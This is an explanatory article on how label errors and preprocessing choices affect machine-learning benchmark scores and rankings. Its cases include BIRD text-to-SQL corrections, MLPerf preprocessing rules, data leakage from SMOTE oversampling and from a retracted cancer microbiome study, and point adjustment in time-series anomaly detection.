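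SFT CodeS-15B, a language model fine-tuned to write SQL, behaved more like model B, and its score fell from 56% to 52%. On two of the items with a missing DISTINCT, it had also left the keyword out, so it was marked correct for making the same mistake as the annotators. CHESS had lost marks for correct answers on five items, including these two, so correcting each of the two labels moved a mark from SFT CodeS-15B to CHESS. Not all of the fall can be explained so simply, because ten of the model's 13 lost marks came on items where the question or background note had changed along with the query, so it was answering a different question the second time.

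### What a sample of 100 can bear

Jin and Zhu measure the change in rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ranking on the 100 original items correlates at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represents BIRD fairly well. The rankings on the original and corrected items correlate at only 0.32.

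Each item is worth one point here, and a system that gets about 70% right has a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus nine points. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because all of them answer the same questions, but if two systems differ on 20 items, the gap between them still has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A system can easily gain or lose several places by luck when many scores are close together.

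The rise of CHESS is too large for that. It gained 26 items and ended up 19 points higher, so it must have lost seven. That split would be very unlikely if gains and losses were equally probable. The study's list of changed items accounts for only four of the seven losses, and the other three may be variation between runs. Most of the individual places in the new ranking are much less certain than the rise of CHESS.

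The correlation of 0.32 is imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the old and new rankings could be unrelated or quite strongly related. But item sampling can't easily explain the drop from 0.85, because both versions use the same 100 questions. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the old ranking, but less reason to trust the new one.

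The new ranking also depends on what the researchers repaired. When they corrected the gold queries by hand but left faulty questions unchanged, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on the fully repaired items. Whether they added the extra database rows made little difference, with a correlation of 0.95.

Larger benchmarks have the same trouble with sampling, even when nobody questions their labels. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed a leaderboard of 173 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems again each time. The leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26.4%. Each leader's plausible places ran from first to sixth, and 13 systems were too close to separate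 from the top. (Drawing fewer than 500 tasks adds some noise of its own.)

The top entry in a ranking has probably had some luck, so winning scores tend to be too high. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 points on this leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Sampling noise is more than twice as large with 100 items as with 500.

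### Does BIRD's hidden test have the same errors?

BIRD's official ranking uses a separate test set with secret labels. If those labels were correct, the errors in the development set would matter less. Outsiders can't audit the test labels, but in *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect evidence of their quality.

SALUS is a program that searches for wrong gold queries. Four language models from three companies each write their own query for every question. Then 44 simple rules vote on whether the gold query is correct. One rule might compare the results of two queries, and another might check that a question beginning "how many" has a query that counts something. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how the rules agree with one another, without human labels. The program uses the clearest cases to learn which language model to trust on which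 type of query, and then judges every gold query.

Zhou and colleagues tested SALUS on 200 random BIRD items that they had checked by hand. It caught 91% of the flawed items, and 81% of the items it flagged were flawed. After adjusting for misses and false alarms, as for Aggarwal and Hu above, they estimate that 37% of BIRD's development labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. For the original Spider benchmark, the estimate is 27%. The BIRD figure is for the November 2025 release, which BIRD's maintainers had already revised. That release still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand in an earlier version.

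The gap between these estimates and Jin and Zhu's 52.8% probably comes from the choice of items, the version of the data and the definition of an error. Even the lower figure is large compared with the one to three points that separate BIRD's top systems. Repairing one item can change the gap between two systems by at most two items' worth, when one gains the mark and the other loses it. Zhou and colleagues assumed that all 564 flawed items (37% of 1,534) cause swings of this size, each in a random direction. The standard deviation of the total swing is then

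$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1\%$$

and a lead must exceed 1.645 times this, or 5.09 points, to be safe with 95% confidence. By that standard, the top system on the development set can't be separated from the next 20.

Zhou and colleagues call this estimate conservative, and in one respect it is, since most repairs would affect two similar systems in the same way or not at all. But it also assumes that the swings are equally likely to favour either system. In the example with models A and B, nearly all of them favour B. The same method would give a safety margin of 10.4 points for that test, but the wrong keys shifted the gap by 13 points, so a margin based on random swings doesn't protect against a system whose answers reflect the annotators' habits.

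For the hidden test, Zhou and colleagues compared its ranking of systems with the development ranking. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the development ranking were as noisy as their estimate implies and the hidden labels were clean, they would expect a τ of 0.41 among the top 30 systems, which means agreement on roughly 70% of pairs. The actual value is 0.664, or agreement on about 83%.

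One explanation is that the two sets contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a system that shares the annotators' habits does well on both. Another, which Zhou and colleagues also mention, is that their calculation overstates the noise. This seems at least as likely, because they assumed the largest possible swing for every flawed item. If the development ranking is less noisy than they suppose, it would agree with a clean test simply because some systems are better than others. Shared errors remain plausible, since both sets belong to the same benchmark, but the correlation alone is weak evidence for them.

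### Cases where the order held

Removing a fair number of bad items from other benchmarks has not changed the top rankings much. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* covered 612 of the 3,076 questions in four benchmarks, going beyond the 445 disputed questions mentioned earlier. Objections to 125 questions stood, so the researchers removed them and recalculated the scores of 12 models. Every model's score rose by two to three points, and the order stayed the same except that one tie broke.

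All 12 models had missed 65 of the 125 removed questions. A question that every model misses lowers every score by the same proportion, so removing it can't change the ranking. Only the other 60 removed questions, 2% of the benchmark, could change it.

Removing the questions broke a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both had scored 86.83%, and after the removal Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. Those percentages imply that Pro had matched the key on 28 of the removed questions and Flash on 19, so Pro lost more marks. The researchers removed questions instead of correcting their keys, which limits how much a model's score can rise. A model that had answered a wrongly keyed question correctly is no longer marked down for it, but doesn't earn the mark either. No clinician has confirmed the 125 objections.

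In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. But when they removed the errors from ImageNet, the ranking of 34 image classification models hardly changed.

They then looked only at the mislabelled images for which human reviewers had agreed on a better label. On the original, wrong labels, the large model NASNet came first of the 34 and the small ResNet-18 came last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet dropped to 29th. Like model B, NASNet had matched the annotators' mistakes more often than the smaller model had. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models may pick up systematic labelling errors from the training data, or that researchers may have chosen these models' designs because they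 scored well on the flawed test. The study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The selection of images may have exaggerated the reversal. The researchers used the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to find suspicious images and propose the new labels. This probably favoured models that classify images similarly to ResNet-50.

These mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the images in the comparison, too few to change the overall ranking. To see what share would change it, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images. When models were scored on corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the mislabelled share reached 9%. They describe this as an increase of just 6 points, but it required discarding about two thirds of the correctly labelled images. ImageNet's ranking was therefore quite stable, and the result is more of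 a warning for noisier datasets, where the model that scores best on the given labels may not be the best model.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the theorem about single labels, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings were typically this stable in the ImageNet era. Models that do well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, also tend to do well on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Accuracy figures don't carry over this way, even between similar datasets, so Hardt concludes that the main value of benchmarks is in their rankings.

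Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. He gives two reasons why the stability of the ImageNet years may not extend to language models. First, every design in the ImageNot experiment trained on the same data, whereas each language model has its own training data, which may include more or less material resembling the test. Second, many language benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the leaders, for instance when the combined score depends on how many rivals a model beats on each task.

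### Which result to expect

These cases are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In the medical audit, about 2% of the questions could affect the order, and on ImageNet the corrected images made up 2.9% of the comparison. Jin and Zhu repaired 48% of their sample, so wrong labels could change the ranking far more. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, left the ranking largely stable.

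The effect of label errors depends on whether models tend to make the same errors, as well as on how many there are. If a data-entry clerk mistypes random letters in an answer key, no model is especially likely to repeat the typos, and the simple formula should work well. If annotators consistently forget to remove duplicates, a model that learned from similar queries may leave them in too. The formula then fails for that model, and a longer test with the same fault will only measure the wrong ranking more precisely. Dorner and Hardt's advice to collect single labels is therefore safest when annotators' mistakes are scattered and unrelated to the models being compared.

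The effect of corrections on a ranking also depends on how the competing models differ. The 34 ImageNet classifiers had all trained on ImageNet's labels, so they had the same chance to learn its errors. The BIRD leaderboard mixes models fine-tuned for SQL with agents built around general-purpose models, which may be one reason the corrections affected them so unevenly.

Rankings are also more fragile when the models have nearly solved the test. On the four-option test with 5% wrong keys, a model with a true accuracy of 98% fails 1.9% of all items through its own mistakes and about 5% because the key is wrong. Wrong keys therefore account for more than 70% of its apparent mistakes, and its rank among other strong models depends largely on which of them happen to agree with those keys. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K is close to this state, and DeepSeek-R1's rank changed markedly when researchers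 revised the benchmark.

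## Which changes to test data are legitimate preprocessing?

Every evaluator alters the test data somehow, if only by wrapping a question in a prompt. Five tests help to separate the harmless changes from those that distort a result. A step is legitimate preprocessing if:

1. the evaluator fixed it before seeing any results (timing);
2. it applies alike to every system in the comparison (equal treatment);
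3. it uses neither the test labels nor the models' outputs (blindness);
4. it leaves the task the same (same task);
5. the evaluator describes it well enough for someone else to repeat it (disclosure).

### How MLPerf draws the line

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems run trained models. A company could gain an advantage by doing awkward work on the images before the clock starts, so the version 0.5 inference rules from MLPerf (2019) leave preprocessing untimed only if it meets three conditions. It must match what the reference model expects, it must be "sample-independent" (the same operation whatever the image shows), and it must be on a list that the organisers approved in advance. The list lets companies do the following:

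- resize images to the size the model processes;
- reorder the colour channels;
- pad the edges, with the warning "don't be creative";
- make "a single, consistent crop";
- subtract the mean and normalise, if the reference model expects it;
- convert between approved number formats.

Any other preprocessing counts toward the measured time. Under the rules, an implementation also "should not encode any information about the content of the input dataset". A script checks the data files against a checksum, a short code that is computed from their contents and changes if anyone edits them.

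MLPerf's Closed division requires preprocessing equivalent to the reference implementation, and only its results may use the plain name "MLPerf". Companies that want to preprocess the data differently can enter the Open division, which allows arbitrary preprocessing, but they must call the result "MLPerf Open" so that nobody mistakes it for a standard one. AIwire (2025) reports that each benchmark's specification still defines the preprocessing pipeline.

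### What goes wrong when a test fails

The timing of these choices matters because small ones can move a score by several points, as Epoch AI's runs on GPQA-Diamond showed. An evaluator who tries many settings, crops, filters or answer-extraction patterns before choosing one can report the best score.

Careful teams still find bugs late. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, a 2026 paper about a data-analysis agent, sets a good example by listing six defects in the team's own scorer, four of which the team found after reporting results internally. One defect made systems that decline to answer look better than they were, because the scorer counted refusals as successes when calculating the cost of a correct answer. The paper also discloses that the team changed one scoring rule just before the test run, and that the rule affected only a secondary metric. A late fix fails the timing test, but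 a list like this at least lets readers check whether the fixes favoured the team's own system.

A step can break equal treatment without anyone intending it. ConditionalQA asks models questions about policy documents, and its official scorer skips any question for which it finds no prediction. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, gave three models 285 of these questions and required answers in a structured format called JSON. Two of the models sometimes failed to return a usable answer. Xiao and Cai then rescored the same files, counting each missing answer as zero:

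| Model | Questions the official scorer counted | Official score | Score over all 285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 261 | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 58.0% | 47.2% |

Gemma went from nearly tied for first place to last. Each model's own output determined which questions it was scored on, so each had in effect taken a different test, and the step also fails the blindness test.

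Competition rules mostly aim to keep the test data from influencing the model, since contestants often have the test inputs. DrivenData, which hosts machine learning competitions, requires contestants to process each test item independently of the others, unless a competition states otherwise. Under its rules, running the training code on the same training data should produce the same model weights even if the test set is replaced or removed. A contestant who normalises images by the average brightness of the test set would fail this check, because that average changes with the test set. Using the average from the training images is allowed.

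The same rule excludes pseudo-labelling, in which a contestant has a model label the test inputs and then trains on those guesses. In a DrivenData forum thread, *Pseudo labeling*, one contestant objected that this doesn't modify the dataset. The organiser replied that the test set "should really be treated as 'unseen' new data". Another contestant had already been training this way for a month and asked for clearer rules next time.

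Organisers forbid labelling test data by hand for the same reason, but only while the data serve as a test. In *Hand labeling*, a thread on the competition site AIcrowd, a contestant asked about labelling the test images from round one when round two used a new set. The organiser allowed it because the old images no longer counted towards the result. *Data manipulation advice* (3B, 2025) quotes a stricter clause from the competition site Zindi. The clause begins "All data manipulation must be done in code" and makes manual labelling grounds for disqualification. 3B, a contestant, reads it as covering the training data too. That would make it stricter than Hardt's principle that anything goes on the training set, but code has the advantage that an organiser can rerun it.

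A step can be fixed in advance, public, blind to the labels and the same for every model, and still not be legitimate preprocessing because it changes what the answers mean. The published scorer for LegalBench's SARA questions, which ask for an amount of tax, includes such a step. It deletes full stops before it reads the number, so an answer of $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713, which the scorer rejects because the reference is $259,487. When Xiao and Cai kept the decimal point, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 83 and 87, depending on the model.

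Disclosure is the easiest of the five to satisfy, yet many researchers fail to do it. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 517 papers on systems that recommend things such as films and products. Of these, 202 (39%) either didn't describe how the data had been prepared or only referred to earlier work.

Even a stated step can be too vague to repeat. The most common one in these papers is to remove users and items with fewer than a set number of interactions, such as five. Removing those users may leave an item with only four interactions, and removing that item may leave another user with only four. A single pass can therefore leave users and items that break the rule, and repeating the filter until nothing changes then produces a smaller dataset. Almost none of the papers explain which method they used. MLPerf's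 rules state, "Results that cannot be replicated are not valid results."

### Six cases, from harmless to indefensible

| Change to the test data | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing images | Legitimate | The operation ignores what the image shows, and everyone can apply the same one. |
| Removing duplicates | Usually legitimate | It stops one item from counting several times. It is not neutral if repeats carry information or the copies have different labels. |
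| Merging fine labels into coarse ones | Legitimate as a stated convention | It makes the task easier, so scores are comparable only with others that use the same merged labels. |
| Dropping items with no valid answer | Legitimate with a reason for each item | Nobody can earn a deserved mark on them, but a reviewer has to read the labels to find them, and the remaining test may differ in content. |
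| Pruning rare users | Only alongside unpruned results | It removes the users who are hardest to serve. |
| Dropping items that a chosen model failed | Not legitimate | The model's own mistakes decide what counts. |

Resizing can still go wrong if an evaluator shrinks the images so far that a small object disappears. The other cases need more explanation.

#### Duplicates

Repeated rows in a recommender dataset often record real events, such as a user playing the same song ten times. Mancino and colleagues describe three ways to reduce them to one row: keep the first event, keep the last, or combine them. Each gives a different record of the user's behaviour, so the evaluator should state which one they used.

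Identical inputs with conflicting labels are harder to handle. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if a recorded series of actions violates a written policy. In the stricter version of its test set, which has 11,545 records, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, 143 records in all. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels. An evaluator who keeps one record from each group is choosing which label counts as correct, and the conflict itself doesn't show which one is right. Removing all 143 records avoids that choice, and is legitimate if the report gives the totals before and after removal, 11,545 and 11,402.

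#### Merged labels

TIMIT is a collection of 6,300 English sentences read aloud by 630 speakers, with every speech sound, or phone, marked by hand. It has 61 phone labels, but researchers normally score systems on 39. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) credits the smaller set to Lee and Hon's *Speaker-independent phone recognition using hidden Markov models* (1989). The 39-phone set merges, for example, the vowels of "cot" and "caught", which many Americans pronounce alike, and discards the label "q", a catch in the throat.

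The merging applies to the labels and to the system's output. Write $g$ for the rule that turns each fine label into its coarse one. For any item,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \;\leq\; \mathbf{1}[g(f(x))=g(y)]$$

because an answer that matches the fine label also matches the merged one, while the reverse need not hold. Merging can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged, apart from any effect of dropping "q". It can also reorder systems. Suppose system A gets 70 of 100 phones right and 20 of its 30 errors are between "cot" and "caught" vowels, while system B gets 75 right and makes no errors of that kind. On merged labels A scores 90 and B still scores 75.

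The 39-phone convention is nevertheless sound for comparing modern systems, because it predates them by decades and depends only on the name of the phone, not on the recording or the system. It is also easy to repeat, since TIMIT comes with the mapping, according to *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2021). Researchers can train on different labels and still compare results. *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018) trained its systems on 48 phones, then mapped their output to 39 and scored it with a standard script so that the results would be compatible with earlier work.

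Some projects need a different label set. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) looked for phone information inside a language model and used 57 classes, after excluding those related to silence. It reports both the number and the exclusions, so readers can see that its results aren't comparable with a 39-phone error rate.

Merging labels after seeing a system's mistakes is not legitimate preprocessing. A team that noticed its document classifier confusing letters with memos and then merged the two categories would be removing its own errors from the score.

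#### Items with no valid answer

Dropping an unanswerable question fails a strict reading of the blindness test, because a reviewer has to compare the question with its label. The exclusion is defensible if the reviewer decides without seeing which systems got the item right, drops it for every system and records why. Xiao and Cai ask anyone who excludes items to report how many there were originally and how many remain.

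Removing flawed questions may leave a test that no longer represents the original. If most of the flawed questions are about law, the new test will cover less law. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) raises this problem about studies in which rankings changed after researchers removed badly written questions. Removing the same number of questions at random shows how much of the change is due to chance, but it can't show that the writing flaws caused the rest. Repairing the flawed questions, keeping the range of topics the same and running every model on both versions would provide better evidence.

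#### Rare users

A recommender system has little data about a user who has rated only two films. Researchers often remove such users, which makes the data denser and reduces the computation needed for experiments. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Siegen, measured how much of five datasets remained after this kind of pruning. Requiring at least five interactions kept 75% of the users in Gowalla, a record of places people visited, but only 14% of those in Yelp's reviews. With a minimum of 20, four of the five datasets lost at least 85% of their users.

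Winter then trained 11 algorithms on the pruned data. The older kinds of algorithm seemed to improve with heavier pruning when the test set was pruned too, but most of that gain vanished on test sets that still included users with few interactions. Winter used default settings and a single split of each dataset, so the exact rankings are uncertain. The result still supports the thesis's advice to report results on pruned data only as a supplement, or to prune the training set and leave the test set whole. The pruning rule should also count only training interactions, because Mancino and colleagues warn that a filter based on the whole dataset can leak test information into training.

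#### Items that a model failed

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right and its developer drops ten of the failures, the score becomes 80/90, or 89%. A rival that failed different items gains less from the change, or even scores lower. Developers can reasonably look at failures to find bad labels, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but a failure alone doesn't justify dropping an item, especially when the developer has a stake in the result.

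### Is a changed test set a new benchmark?

Correcting a wrong label can't pass the blindness test, because the editor has to look at the label. It often fails on timing as well, since many errors are noticed only when good models' answers differ from the answer key. Evaluators disagree about what should follow from this.

Some hold that any change to a test set makes a new benchmark. Their best argument is that old and new scores are no longer comparable. WorkBench tests agents on office tasks, and *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a corrected version. The corrections changed the wording or reference answer of 56 tasks (8%). Including changes to the grading, they affected about 14% of tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. Someone comparing a 2024 score on the old version with a 2026 score on the new one could credit the newer model with eight points that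 came from the corrections.

Repairs can also introduce faults. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool that checks multiple-choice questions against 19 rules of good writing, found that MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder but added writing errors. When language models rewrote flawed questions from another benchmark, TruthfulQA, the tool found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised items. A revised test may also be no better as a measure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared commonsense benchmarks with their reworked versions and found that most ranked models in much the same way. The reworked versions predicted how models did on other tasks no better than the originals.

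People who take this view want a report to name the exact version and compare only systems that ran on it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* come close to this. They allow comparisons only between versions that MLCommons designates as compatible, and they require any difference in version or division to be stated in the same text, table or figure as the comparison.

Others think that continuing to score against known errors distorts results more than correcting them would. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines an agent benchmark whose scorer passed many failed attempts. The researchers replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 attempts on a clean database and compared each final state with the correct one. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop was uneven and changed which system looked better, so keeping the old scores for continuity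 would have left the wrong system ahead.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) revised the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, and six models scored between 30 and 40 points higher on the revised items. Much of that gain is expected, because a model that answers correctly scores close to zero on items with wrong answer keys. The gains on the full set were smaller. But a reader of the original scores would have taken many of the lost marks for the models' mistakes. On this view, a report that uses the uncorrected test should at least state how many items are known to be wrong, and one that uses a corrected test should give the number of changes and the evidence for them.

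Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what changed. Xiao and Cai distinguish repairs that leave the question unchanged from those that alter it. In a set of tax problems, they found that the reference program did not implement an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Fixing this changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Because the questions stayed the same, Xiao and Cai could score the same responses against both keys, and all three models scored higher with the corrected one. It would be odd to call this a new task, and there is little reason to prefer the old key except for comparison with older results.

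A set of airline baggage problems in the same benchmark had a different defect. The instructions did not say how to allocate the bags. Adding a rule to choose the cheapest allocation gives the problem a definite answer, but the models answered without that rule. Xiao and Cai call the result an amended task, and it needs new responses from every model. The case for treating the changed test as a new benchmark is much stronger here.

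If the questions stay the same, reporting both scores gives each side most of what it asks for. This takes little extra work if the evaluator has kept the models' outputs. The researchers who replayed the 4,320 attempts couldn't have run them again, because the provider didn't offer fixed versions of its models, but they could correct the scores using the saved actions.

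## How can preprocessing distort a reported result?

Preprocessing can make a score badly wrong even when every reference label is right. It may leak information about the labels into the inputs, let the scorer use the labels to improve a system's predictions, or change what counts as a match. In most of the cases below, researchers followed a routine common in their field, and reviewers saw nothing odd in it.

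### Near-copies of the test cases

Some researchers hope to predict preterm birth (birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy) from electrohysterograms, which record the electrical activity of the uterus through patches on the abdomen. A public database from 2008 holds 300 of these recordings, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from pregnancies that ended early. Many papers reported almost perfect predictions on it, although doctors still can't predict preterm birth reliably. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reviewed 24 machine learning studies of the database and suspected that 11 had made the mistake of oversampling too early.

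Oversampling deals with a shortage of one class. A model that always predicts "term" is right 87% of the time here, so it has little reason to learn what a preterm recording looks like. Researchers therefore invent extra preterm cases until the classes are equal. A popular method, SMOTE, takes a real preterm case $x_i$ and one of its nearest preterm neighbours $x_j$, and puts a new case at a random point on the line between them:

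$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Oversampling does no harm if the researcher sets the test cases aside first and creates synthetic cases only from the training data. It can distort the result if it comes before the split. Balancing this database takes 224 synthetic recordings, about six for every real preterm one. If the researcher then divides everything into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, a typical test part has about 26 recordings labelled preterm, of which only four are real. The other 22 lie between real recordings that are mostly in the training data. The training data also contains synthetic recordings made from the four real ones.

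SMOTE uses the labels to decide where to add synthetic cases, so only preterm recordings have synthetic cases close to them. A model can then learn that anything in a tight cluster is preterm, without learning anything about pregnancy.

To show how large the effect can be, Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 points of pure noise and labelled 10% of them positive at random. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. They also re-implemented the 11 suspected studies, seven of which had reported an AUC:

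| Oversampling | AUC on random noise | AUC on preterm recordings (seven studies) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.44–0.58 |
| After the split | 0.48 | 0.47–0.62 |
| Before the split | 0.95 | 0.92–0.99 |
| As published | – | 0.89–0.99 |

The re-implementations don't prove the order in which the original teams worked. Vandewiele and colleagues had to guess some settings, and they chose ones that favoured the original studies. But they came close to the published figures only by oversampling before the split. The figures obtained without this error are uncertain because they depend on 38 preterm recordings, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain a gap of 0.3 or more. Oversampling after the split helped a little, raising AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 across the 11 methods.

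The 11 studies appeared between 2013 and 2020, some in prominent journals. When a reviewer of their paper remarked that the mistake was quite obvious, Vandewiele and colleagues replied that they had written about it because so many reviewers had missed such an obvious mistake.

### Tumour types written into the data

Normalisation can leak labels as well. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues looked for microbial DNA in samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of genetic data from tumours and healthy tissue. They reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had distinctive microbial signatures and that most of their models could identify a cancer type with 95–100% accuracy.

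In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) found two separate faults in a table of cancer microbiome data and its processing. The table covered 17,625 samples and 1,993 microbial genera (groups of related species). Each cell held the number of reads, or short stretches of DNA, from one sample that a program had matched to one genus.

One error was in the read counts. Many published bacterial genomes contain fragments of human DNA by mistake, and the team had left the human genome out of the database it matched reads against. Millions of human reads therefore matched bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the original table had an average of 560,000 reads for *Streptococcus*, and the reanalysis found 36.

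The other fault was in the normalisation. Samples from different hospitals and sequencing machines differ for reasons unrelated to cancer. To remove those differences, the team used a supervised method, in which the analyst specifies the biological differences to preserve. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that this step introduced information about tumour type into the data. They could not say exactly what went wrong, but they could see the result by comparing the tables before and after normalisation.

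Hepandensovirus is a virus that infects shrimp. In the raw table, only one of the 17,625 samples has any reads for it, and that sample is not one of the 79 from adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 carcinoma samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the table had a value that low. A model that flags every sample at or below this value finds 90% of these carcinomas, and nearly half of the samples it flags are carcinomas, although the cancer accounts for fewer than one sample in 200. In one version of the data, the original model for this cancer gave the shrimp virus more weight than any other feature.

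Because a few odd columns might not matter much, Gihawi and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a model could use to distinguish cancers. They replaced each zero with its normalised value, kept the 12,803 primary tumours and 66 genera for which they had such values, and ran the original team's code. The resulting models correctly identified a median of 94% of the tumours of their cancer type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the AUC was as good as in the original study or better. This is strong evidence that normalisation alone could have produced much of the published accuracy.

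The original team defended its conclusions using updated methods in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (February 2024). *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors, after expert reviewers had considered both sides. By then the paper had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), and had helped launch the biotech company Micronoma.

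At least a dozen other studies had reused the data, including one that predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. That study's three authors reanalysed their data with an updated method, couldn't reproduce their results and withdrew the paper (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*).

Tumours may still contain microbes despite the retraction. *The new microbiome on the block* points to decades of experimental evidence for them in at least a few tumour types. For head and neck cancer, *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared bacterial abundances calculated from the Atlas with those from a separate laboratory method. The correlation with the laboratory results was −0.03 for the retracted study's method and 0.73 for another method of analysing Atlas data. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent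 reliability* finds that many reported links between microbes and tumours in the Atlas are unreliable but that some hold up, including one for a *Streptococcus* species in oral cancer.

### One hit that counts as a hundred

The leaks above change the data given to a model, but in time-series anomaly detection, researchers for years used the test labels to change a model's predictions after it had made them.

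An anomaly detector monitors a stream of measurements, such as the number of orders on a website, and flags moments when something seems wrong. The labels mark each moment as normal or anomalous, and anomalies usually come in segments because a fault lasts for a while. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a scoring step that became known as point adjustment. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, the scorer marks every point in the segment as detected. This is fairly sensible, because an engineer who gets one alert during an outage will look into it and find the rest of the anomaly.

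The scorer then calculates F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of anomalous points flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of anomalous points missed.

Consider a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous segments of 100 points each, and a "detector" that flags 5% of points at random. On average it flags 25 of the 500 anomalous points and 475 of the 9,500 normal ones. The chance that it misses a whole segment is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so adjustment turns nearly all 500 anomalous points into hits:

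| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points flagged | 25 | 497 |
| False alarms | 475 | 475 |
| Anomalous points missed | 475 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

A lucky hit counts as 100 correctly flagged points, but a false alarm counts as only one error, because the scorer never extends false alarms. The random detector does even better when it flags less often, with an adjusted F1 of about 0.77 at a rate of 2%. That is higher than the score of a real detector that finds three of the five segments in full and raises no false alarms, which gets 0.75 with or without adjustment. Longer segments inflate the random detector's score further. If the 500 anomalous points formed one segment, random flags at 1% would score about 0.91.

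Point adjustment therefore fails the blindness test from the previous section, since the labels determine which predictions the scorer rewrites. Applying it to every system doesn't fix this, because it helps scattered guesses more than careful detection.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) shows that random scores could match the state of the art on real benchmarks after point adjustment. It also finds that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods without the adjustment, so the field had other problems too. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises one algorithm's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

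*Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports that almost all recent deep learning methods still used point adjustment despite the criticism, often without clearly stating it, and that some papers compared their own adjusted scores with other methods' unadjusted ones. The researchers also ran simple neural networks and linear models as baselines, and these outperformed many of the elaborate methods.

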